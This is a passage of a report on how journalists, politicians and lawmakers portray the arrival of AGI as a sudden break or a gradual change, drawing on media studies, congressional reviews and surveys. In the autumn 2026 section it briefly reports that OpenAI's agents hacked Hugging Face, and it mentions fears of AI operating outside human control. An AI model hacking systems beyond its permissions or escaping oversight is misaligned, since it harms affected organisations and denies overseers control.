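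*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a much larger but cruder study of earlier coverage. It searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then looked in these for four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject: international or business competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 of the AI articles, or 2.6 per cent, used any of these frames. Many of the others reported company news.

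We can't conclude that 97 per cent of AI coverage was calm, because a computer searched for particular phrases, such as "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and would have missed the same idea in other words. None of the four frames was about AGI. The search counted "existential risk" under killer robots and "AI revolution" under the gold rush, so stories about a sudden break would have ended up in different categories or in none. The most common frame was competition, with 1,702 occurrences. Describing AI development as a race may encourage readers to imagine AGI as a moment of victory, because a race has a finishing line, but the category also included ordinary rivalry between companies.

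### Coverage after ChatGPT

ChatGPT changed the amount of AI coverage more clearly than its tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage rose tenfold after the launch, focused more on experts and leaders, and associated AI more with danger. But *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, which used software to classify 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, rated 5.1 per cent as negative and 18.3 per cent as positive. Nearly two-thirds took no particular position on the future or on whether AI was good or bad.

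A story about a machine waking up also requires the machine to have something like a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* analyses 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Journalists sometimes wrote about language models as if they had minds, but this was not the dominant way of describing them. It varied more between outlets than between regions, and some journalists used such language to criticise AI companies.

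Several researchers have instead found that news coverage presents AI as unavoidable. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their conclusion that the newspapers treated AI's impact as inevitable but its course as uncertain. An inevitable change can still be slow, as ageing is. All three newspapers compared AI both to nuclear weapons, which explode in an instant, and to climate change, which happens over decades, so the comparisons suggest opposite speeds.

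British news coverage can lead readers to expect something like AGI without describing a moment when it arrives. *What to expect when you're expecting robots* argues that news outlets there constructed a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together seem able to solve almost any problem. Readers who accept this portrayal may expect far too much from AI, but they would expect it from many products spreading through society rather than from one machine being switched on. The paper interprets selected texts, so it can't show how common the portrayal was.

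None of these studies separates AGI from AI in general. In *Expecting AGI*, Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex proposes to identify which expectations of AGI American national newspapers express, how often, and how this has changed. He writes in his conference abstract that newspapers construct AGI as "urgent and inevitable", but gives no counts. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the audiences of news and entertainment, so it can't show what share of news coverage presents AGI as a sudden break.

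Even a small share of coverage could amount to many stories. The European Commission's research centre, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 6,800 a month. If only 1 per cent of them had presented AGI as a sudden break, that would still have been about 68 articles a month. A critic could easily collect dozens of examples even if the other 99 per cent of articles did not present AGI that way.

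### Why news favours events

Newspapers can make gradual change look abrupt without predicting a sudden break. A new model has a launch date, a name and a company spokesman, but when a hospital's staff use AI for slightly more of their paperwork every month, no single day's change would make the front page.

In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says companies constantly release products that generate stories, but "what is missing is follow-up reporting" on whether the product worked and whether people adopted it. Those questions take longer to answer, and by then journalists have moved on to the next launch. The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel adds that reporters all cover whatever is filling their social media feeds, so the same launch appears everywhere at once.

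The headlines in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* follow this pattern, with peaks in October 2024 and January 2025 that coincided with major AI developments. French newspapers followed a similar pattern before ChatGPT. They began to write more about AI's risks in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. Their overall coverage of AI peaked in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy.

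Someone who learns about AI from the news therefore sees it mainly when companies or governments want attention. She gets a few widely spaced reports and has to guess what happened between them. She may conclude that AI advances in leaps even if each article is accurate and cautious.

Threatening stories also attract more readers. Two journalists who wrote about AI, Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker and Ryan Heath, then at Axios, say so in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. This mainly favours disaster over good news, but it also favours sudden change over gradual change, because a disaster usually makes a better story if it happens all at once.

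### Who gets to describe the future

Reporters can't observe AGI, so they have to ask others what it will be like. Imbrie and colleagues found that political leaders and heads of technology companies, such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk, appeared most often in articles with one of their four frames, while academics and computer scientists appeared less. Nearly a fifth of all uses of the frames came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, so some of this coverage was written by companies about themselves.

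The label "AI" may have changed which sources reporters use. According to *AI hype in journalism*, reporters writing about automation used to rely on government officials, but turned to technology executives once they started calling the subject AI.

Articles that quote different kinds of sources also differ greatly in tone. Vicsek and colleagues compared articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product they discussed, including its academic developers, with articles that quoted others.

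| Whom the article cited | Number of articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles of the first kind were also almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that cited only people without a stake. When grand claims appeared, they were often limited to a sentence or two connected with the product's developers.

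The table doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter who writes about a promising new product will call the company that made it, and one who investigates a scandal will call its critics. But the table suggests how a cautious newspaper can still repeat a company's vision of AGI. The reporter needs a sentence about where the technology is heading, and the most confident answer often comes from someone selling it. The effect might have reversed since 2022, because some company leaders now warn of catastrophe. A newspaper that relies on them will sound more alarmed, even if its methods haven't changed.

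### How a headline changes a forecast

Forecasts usually come with conditions that a headline has little room for. In March 2025 the website Tech Policy Press ran the headline *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* on a piece about the AAAI survey, in which 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The survey question was about whether current methods would lead to AGI, but the headline is about when AGI will arrive. A respondent who expected a better method to produce AGI by 2028 would have been among the 76 per cent despite disagreeing with the headline, and one who expected current methods to succeed in 2060 would have been among the other 24 per cent despite agreeing with it. The answers alone can't show how many respondents held either view.

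The headline may well have been true anyway. In the larger surveys from 2023 and 2024, AI researchers put the year with even odds of AGI in the 2040s. But readers of the headline wouldn't learn that most of these specialists doubted current methods, which is a reason to think AGI might arrive late but suddenly.

News coverage can also leave out the odds attached to a warning. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article. Five days later, NBC's *Today* programme opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" and with AI developers' fears for humanity. ABC's evening news did give a "greater than 10%" chance within a decade.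 Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) quotes both programmes to mock them, but itself summarises the story as AI possibly destroying humanity within a decade, without giving the odds at that point.

A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year if the danger is constant, and it leaves a 90 per cent chance that the event doesn't happen. Someone could reasonably find even 1 per cent a year intolerable, but would picture the next decade very differently from someone who had heard only "doomsday". Readers also can't learn from the number or the headline how abruptly AI will improve, because people could lose control of AI after many small steps as well as after a single leap.

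### The complaint that journalists ignore AGI

Some people inside journalism have made the opposite accusation, that reporters don't take AGI seriously enough. In December 2024 Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about journalism, published Shakeel Hashim's prediction for the coming year, *The media reckons with AGI*. Hashim wrote that most journalists dismissed AGI as a marketing stunt, while people at AI companies were sincerely trying to build it and many expected to succeed within two years. He compared this with climate change, which the scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about in 1988. For decades afterwards, Hashim argued, reporters presented settled science as a dispute between two sides.

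Hashim wanted newsrooms to expand their coverage of AI, to examine how the police and the military might use or abuse AGI, and to ask whether governments were doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even a gradual arrival of AGI would raise these questions, so his argument doesn't depend on a sudden break. He had a professional interest in expanded AI coverage, as he edited Transformer, a publication about AI, and worked for Tarbell, which pays for fellowships and grants in AI journalism. He disclosed the connection. Evidence from 2021 and 2022 supports part of his description, because the few elite newspaper articles that mentioned AGI tended to dismiss it.

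The climate comparison is weaker because Hansen could point to measured warming and a well-understood cause in 1988, while experts in 2024 disagreed about when AGI would come and even what it was. A reporter who quoted both sides in 2024 was therefore describing a real disagreement. Hashim himself accepted that the people predicting AGI might be wrong.

Within three months of his article, two of the best-known journalists at the New York Times had told readers that AGI was near. In March 2025 the paper published a podcast by Ezra Klein under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" and a column by Kevin Roose called "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". The headline on Klein's podcast presents a forecast as a fact. Roose expected a company to claim AGI soon, probably in 2026 or 2027, but he also expected people to argue about whether the claim was true, so his column didn't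 describe a clean break.

Alongside these columns, news outlets continued to publish dismissive coverage of AGI. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, in MIT Technology Review, compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because AGI's definition is vague and its predicted arrival date keeps moving (Heaven, 2025). In February 2026, the Atlantic used the teasing headline *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* for an article about predictions that an all-powerful AI would arrive that year (Wong, 2026).

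The two complaints may therefore be about different parts of the same newspapers. News reporters write mostly about products, share prices and lawsuits, where AGI rarely comes up. Columnists and magazine writers have space to discuss it and tend to have strong views. A critic who reads mainly the opinion pages could conclude that journalists are obsessed with AGI, and one who reads the technology news that they ignore it.

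### The autumn of 2026

Some prominent coverage became much darker in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that two of the three main American networks had opened their evening news with fears of an AI apocalypse.

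TIME's 12 October cover story was called "The AI Tipping Point", and a tipping point is by definition a sudden break. According to Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), the story presents a scenario in which AI starts to improve itself and accelerates until nobody can manage it. This is the same scenario as Good's intelligence explosion. Townhall, a conservative site, objected that two of the three writers had ties to Tarbell that TIME had not disclosed, but it conceded that this didn't make their concerns unfounded.

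Critics from several political directions complained about the coverage. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the technology industry of persuading the press to spread the industry's doomsday talk. The French critic Thibault Prévost argued similarly in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), calling the coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry. Bonilla suspected a campaign to help AI companies through regulation. By contrast, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argued that the summer's hacking incidents justified fear and aggressive regulation.

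These writers chose their examples to make a point, and some of the critics also give counterexamples. Bonilla credits CBS with more nuanced coverage of the same story. The Guardian article that MK summarises put six alarming claims about AI to experts. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of bots might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and Gary Marcus called it "absurd" to suppose that all of it was vulnerable. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares* reprinted a moderate Fox News column in Spanish. The columnist didn't think most of the media had joined the pessimists, but thought the volume of stories had created a sense of imminent crisis.

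More stories don't necessarily help readers judge what they read. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained in the Irish Times that the coverage left people without enough answers. In November, Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, criticised journalists for giving a platform to people such as Nick Bostrom and Daniel Kokotajlo while knowing little about the movement those people came from. Émile Torres belonged to that movement for ten years and is now one of its harshest critics.

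No content analysis of these months seems to have been published yet, so nobody can say how much the average article changed. The front pages and opening headlines clearly became more frightening, but they were mostly about extinction, hacking and calls for a slowdown, and a story can be frightening without claiming that AGI will arrive in a single moment. To measure any change, researchers could apply the coding scheme of Vicsek and colleagues to the same three newspapers for the second half of 2026. They would need to add a question about whether each article describes AGI as one event or as a series of steps.

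## How do politicians speak of AGI, and why?

Reporters who write about the future of AI often quote politicians, but by August 2026 most politicians had said little in public about AGI. Those who mentioned it talked mainly about a race with China, a danger to humanity or an upheaval coming soon. Few described a particular moment when everything would change.

### What members of Congress have said

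The broadest evidence is a January 2026 review of every member of the US Congress, which one person did with a few hundred dollars' worth of AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member seemed to take AGI, how much they feared for humanity's survival, and how far competition with China dominated their views.

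Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, or 4 per cent, seemed to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, although those most worried about human survival were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties talked a lot about China.

The count of 20 is rough. The reviewer checked the quotations and some of the scores, and warned that the scores were noisy. The list includes Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, for saying that AI would probably be among the century's "most consequential technology transformations". Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like electricity, could say the same. The list leaves out Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, who said in a hearing that anyone who felt no urgency about AI wasn't paying attention. Members may also hold views they have never expressed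 in public. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would still be a small minority.

Politicians who do talk about very advanced AI tend to reach for a comparison from history.

| Politician | What he or she compared AI with | How long the original took |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Sherman, Democratic representative | Our ancestors' arrival among the Neanderthals | Thousands of years |
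| Ted Lieu, Democratic representative | The steam engine, soon to become a supersonic jet | Many decades |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transport secretary | The Enlightenment or the Industrial Revolution, "only much more quickly" | Generations |
| Brett Guthrie, Republican representative | The dollar becoming the world's reserve currency | Decades |
| Elissa Slotkin, Democratic senator | Nuclear weapons | A few years to build, an instant to explode |
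| Pete Ricketts, Republican senator | The moon landing | Eight years of work, then a single day |

Only the last two comparisons suggest a single moment, and neither senator used them to make that point. Slotkin meant that AI, like nuclear weapons, raises questions about who may use it and under what rules. Ricketts was drawing a contrast, because he thought the finish line in AI was "far less clear", though he said it might be AGI.

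Members of Congress came closest to speaking of AGI as a sudden break in June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects their remarks. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could give rise to "an independent AGI or ASI actor", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about the risks of automating AI research, and Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

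According to the newsletter Transformer, such questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. But its writer admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking, since Congress then seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. The hearing is also a poor guide to what members of Congress believe, because most of them weren't in the room, and those who were had just heard a witness call superintelligence one of the greatest threats to human existence.

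### What national security specialists and local officials expect

Elected politicians rarely give dates for AGI, but some of the officials who advise them have given them anonymously. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, typically for ten years, and some had been generals or under secretaries.

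The survey defined "AGI-like systems" as advanced AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected them by 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035. Respondents typically expected superintelligence about five years after AGI-like systems, although twenty said it would never come. Five years would be a very fast transformation, but it is much longer than the weekend it takes in film plots.

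These dates are earlier than most expert panels give. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as close to the predictions of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about only "weakly general" AI. They could instead have used the forecast of the expert panel at the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four work. That panel had just given a much later date, though for a more demanding definition.

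The sample probably leans towards people who expect AGI soon. The think tank invited 350 people through professional contacts and respondents' suggestions, and those with no interest in AI had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions, even for the $150 it offered. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. This funding doesn't make the answers wrong, and the think tank states that supporters have no say in its conclusions, but the survey can't represent the whole national security establishment.

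One question was closely related to whether AGI would arrive suddenly. Respondents were asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 per cent were confident that they would, while 39 per cent were sceptical. Only 5 per cent were very confident. The answers don't show how many expected a sudden break, because a sceptic might instead expect steady progress that officials fail to notice.

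Many of the respondents' fears were about gradual change. When asked to rank the top three threats from AI, 39 per cent included people slowly ceding agency to it. In written answers, several described a loss of control as the erosion of human oversight, with staff forgetting how to do the work they have handed over to machines. Others said AGI was not a useful idea for policy.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreports this as 33 per cent of respondents expecting it to happen. Someone who gives an event a one-in-three chance thinks it probably won't happen. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

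Local politicians have had more familiar worries. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 per cent expected more misinformation, and 48 per cent expected fewer jobs in their area, while 17 per cent expected more. None of these effects requires AGI, let alone its sudden arrival. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years.

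### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

The best-documented case of a leader repeating a forecast of imminent human-level AI is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave on 20 May 2025. According to the official record, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Now, she said, "we expect this to happen already next year".

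She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, as the text on the website of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, shows. The EU had fixed 90 per cent of its spending in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and she used AI as an example of how quickly such plans go out of date. Her argument didn't need a forecast for 2026, since not knowing how fast AI will improve is itself a reason to keep some money in reserve. A confident date also seems out of place in a speech about how unpredictable the world has become.

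On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The Commission had disclosed, after a lengthy process, that she had relied on remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The signatories called these remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reprinted on a Czech blog as *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025).

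According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech. The Commission had some room for this interpretation because AI that "approaches" human reasoning has not necessarily reached it, but von der Leyen had named a year, and the spokesperson did not defend that date.

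The signatories had a good point about her sources. All three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and their companies are worth more if governments believe them. Her earlier date of 2050 is also close to the results of surveys of AI researchers at the time. If it came from forecasts like these, most of the change she described came from a change of sources, because the researchers' median had moved only to the 2040s.

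Her critics had a weaker case when they treated the claim itself as plainly unscientific. "Approach human reasoning" is so vague that it is hard to refute. People would disagree about whether the time horizons METR was measuring by late 2026 fit that description. Company heads also have a better forecasting record than their motives might suggest, as Todd's comparison showed.

Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), claim in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the problem extends beyond one speech. They cite the prediction in the Commission's AI Continent plan that the next generation of models will bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, as saying that machines now surpass people in intelligence for the first time. They link such language to the EU's aim of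 tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, despite the electricity and water this would require. But they don't show that the EU would have planned fewer data centres without the talk of AGI, and a government might want more of them for ordinary commercial reasons.

Von der Leyen has also made a purely economic case for AI, which does not depend on whether AGI ever arrives. In August 2026 she urged European businesses to make great strides in AI to compensate for the continent's loss of economic power, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). She said that cheap imported energy, open trade, growing access to the Chinese market and American protection had "all disappeared".

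### The contrast with China

American politicians often describe a race with China to AGI, but Chinese policymakers seem to pay AGI less attention. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how several governments write about AI, and describes Chinese policy as part of national development planning, in which AI is a tool for modernising the economy and keeping society stable. Speculation about human extinction plays little part. Officials who think this way would measure success by how many factories and hospitals use AI, which fits gradual diffusion better than a race to AGI.

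The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a study of policy documents in which China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments can agree on that and still disagree about whether there will be a decisive moment. Published plans are also weak evidence of private beliefs, and a Chinese official who expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have good reasons not to say so in public.

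### Urgency, races and legal triggers

Politicians have practical reasons to talk about a turning point even if they expect gradual change. One is that interest in AI comes in bursts, and anyone who wants a law has to act during one. Hatz and colleagues found that support for regulating AI among local officials rose from 56 to 74 per cent between spring 2022 and spring 2023, and among Republican officials from 43 to 68 per cent. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The researchers can't rule out other causes, but they expect support to jump again when AI next makes a visible advance. Members of Congress introduced 88 bills on AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

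International leaders react to bursts of attention too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short statement by prominent researchers and executives that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed steps towards global rules for AI. He called the alarm bells "deafening" and said the world had to take the warnings seriously. A warning of trouble from AI growing steadily over thirty years would probably not have drawn such a quick response.

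People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy use this kind of urgency. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. MIRI warns of extinction and wants governments to be able to switch off the development of superintelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants governments not to hinder progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by critics of the industry, wants the communities that AI harms to have power over how, or whether, people build it. In all three texts, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the future depends on a "critical juncture" at which people must act decisively or lose their chance.

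This fits MIRI well but DAIR badly. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR doesn't imagine AI having a single endpoint. DAIR's text describes injustices that will persist unless people organise against them, which is true of most political causes, and it involves no particular moment. The comparison uses only one text from each camp, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Oldenburg and Papyshev also don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

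Competition with China is another reason, because a race is easier to explain if it has an end. Voters can understand the goal of reaching AGI before China, and a committee can fund it. If progress is gradual, the goal becomes staying a few months ahead indefinitely, and there is no point at which the race is won. Fisher and Severini add that the belief in a finish line reinforces itself. If two governments each think that the first to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, each has a reason to hurry and sees the other's hurry as proof that the advantage is real.

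Some security specialists doubt that the race has a finishing line. One practitioner surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggested that the decisive competition might be over whose models become standard in other countries' governments, armies and businesses. That contest would look more like the spread of a telephone network than the moon landing, and the winner might become clear only years afterwards.

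Legislators also need to say when a law applies. A bill can't order companies to be more careful as their models gradually become more capable, because no court could decide whether they had complied. It needs a test that a model either passes or fails, and AGI is an obvious candidate for anyone worried about machines that match people. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used a different threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise such thresholds for assuming that more computation always means more danger.

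Lawmakers may draw a sharp legal line without believing that the change itself is sharp. Judgement develops gradually, but most countries let people vote at 18 because the alternative was to test every voter's judgement. People may forget, though, that lawmakers chose the line for convenience. Once AGI appears in a statute or a treaty, it can start to look like a natural event that scientists will one day detect.

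### How companies supply the story

Von der Leyen's sources show one way a company's forecast can end up in a political speech. Practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey worried that companies had similar influence in Washington. They wrote that officials lacked the technical skills to check what companies told them, and one warned that this let companies shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest".

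Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how two of those companies' leaders describe the future. He compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Both appeared in the autumn of 2024, and Barkett finds the same four moves in each:

- The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises people who talk about AGI like prophets, but goes on to imagine the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
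- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but they don't change the conclusion.
- The writer's company seems necessary to a good outcome, although he hardly mentions it or its commercial interests.

Describing AGI as simply the next age makes a politician who opposes it look foolish, as if he were trying to prevent the Industrial Revolution. Barkett mainly argues that companies use this story to make their own investment decisions look like the course of history. Because two competitors with different attitudes to risk both tell it, he concludes that their position in the industry leads them to do so.

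Two essays are a small basis for that conclusion, and Barkett's method makes it hard to show that a company leader isn't using the strategy. He counts bold claims as evidence of it, and also counts caveats if the claims that follow are still bold. Yet the limits Amodei lists, such as the slow pace of experiments, do seem to moderate his predictions a little. His main guess is that AI could speed up biology about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, although he is open to a much larger speedup. Barkett also doesn't say whether readers, including politicians, believed either essay.

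Barkett describes a story about inevitability rather than suddenness. An "age" lasts a long time. Altman writes that most jobs will change more slowly than people think, and a few months later his company publicly gave up its earlier view of AGI as a single moment. So if politicians picture AGI as one dramatic event, these essays are unlikely to be the main reason.

Investors give the companies a financial reason to promise a transformation. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, which creates brief excitement and usually ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", the promise that civilisation will be transformed at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investment and attention can continue for years. He argues that venture capital encourages deep hype because venture capitalists put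 money into unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Even a small chance of enormous growth can justify a far higher valuation than a promise of slightly better office software could. For example, an investor who sees a 1 per cent chance that a company will one day be worth $10 trillion could justify valuing it at $100 billion now, if she ignores the wait.

Belsunces Gonçalves' paper is theoretical and draws on statements by people who promote AGI, so it can't show how much of the investment depends on hype and how much on products that customers already pay for. His definition of deep hype also fits a promise that AI will "eventually" transform civilisation, which is impossible to check, better than it fits a forecast for next year. Company leaders who make such a short-term forecast risk their credibility, because it can fail in public within months, and deep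 hype is supposed to avoid that risk.

The paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* examines what happens when governments and researchers adopt the companies' goal as their own. Co-author Eryk Salvaggio summarised its six "traps" for Tech Policy Press. People wrongly assume they agree on what AGI means. They do bad science, because almost any result can count as a step towards a vague goal. They treat AGI as purely technical when it involves political choices, and they adopt goals because money is available for them. They put off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will make them later, and they leave out groups the technology will affect, such as trade unions.

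Salvaggio uses Ezra Klein's podcast episode about AGI to show how the term's meaning shifts. Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's White House on AI. During the conversation, AGI was first described as a system that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better, and later as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that the second description would cover a pocket calculator. He exaggerates, but listeners could have come away with several different ideas of what the government expected.

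AGI may appeal to politicians partly because it gives them a reason to postpone decisions. Salvaggio suggests that a leader with many connected problems and no solution to any of them may crave what AI companies offer. A government that expects AGI to soon work out how to deal with climate change, for example, can approve new power stations for data centres today and leave the emissions for later. This reasoning works best if AGI arrives as a single event that solves many problems at once, because a gradual series of better tools would leave the government with the same choices every year. Salvaggio offers no evidence that any particular leader has reasoned this way, and he says he is giving his own view of the paper, not that of all its authors.

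He proposes that governments instead ask for AI that does specific, useful things. In the AAAI survey, 77 per cent of specialists similarly put systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

### Sincere belief and the choice of a historical comparison

People who predict AGI may still be sincere. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in 2024 that people in policy debates often treated talk of AGI as fantasy or "a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers inside the leading companies pursued it as "an entirely serious goal". Fisher and Severini quote her to show how differently the two groups see AGI. The security specialists' survey suggests that this difference had narrowed by 2026, at least among officials who follow AI closely.

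A sincere belief can also serve the believer's interests. A person who believes that AGI is near is more likely to join an AI company, and once she joins, her friends, colleagues and shares make the belief more comfortable. Her sincerity is a reason for politicians to take her seriously, but it doesn't make her forecast accurate. The same applies to campaigners against AGI, who also recruit people who already agree with them.

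Fisher and Severini think the disagreement has less to do with technical knowledge than with views of history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. To take either position, they argue, a person has to answer three questions that no experiment can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside a living brain, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or runs out.

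People have long given confident answers to the third question. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling, inferred a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil used much the same method with computer chips to reach his date for the singularity. Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, Theodore Modis, believes that every kind of growth eventually slows and follows an S-curve.

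They can disagree for decades because an S-curve and an exponential look alike at first. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is only 10 per cent lower than an exponential's. By the time the slowdown is obvious, much of the growth has already happened. The sceptics' method has also failed. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, 92 per cent of Americans were online.

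Fisher and Severini go too far in calling such disagreements subjective instead of technical. Whether AI is already speeding up AI research is a factual question, and METR and Google DeepMind have both tried to answer it with measurements since Fisher and Severini's paper appeared in January 2025. Better measurements could change the mind of a reasonable person in either camp. But a minister can't learn what the world will look like after AGI from measurements of today's systems, and she has little else to go on except comparisons with the past.

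The comparison a politician chooses affects which questions she asks. If she compares AGI to the atomic bomb, she will ask who will get it first and how to stop others from stealing it, whereas the steam engine will lead her to ask about factory inspectors, displaced workers and who owns the railways.

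## Which laws and policy proposals treat AGI as a threshold?

None of the main AI laws in force in Europe or the United States uses AGI as a threshold. Legislators have mostly chosen measurable triggers, such as the computation used to train a model, a company's revenue or the number of people hurt in an accident. But AGI or superintelligence is the threshold in a commercial contract, a proposed national crash programme and several proposed bans.

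### Compute thresholds

Regulators want to identify models that might be dangerous before anyone uses them. They can't test a model before it is trained, but its developer knows roughly how many calculations the training will take, because it has to reserve the chips. A compute threshold uses that number as a stand-in for capability.

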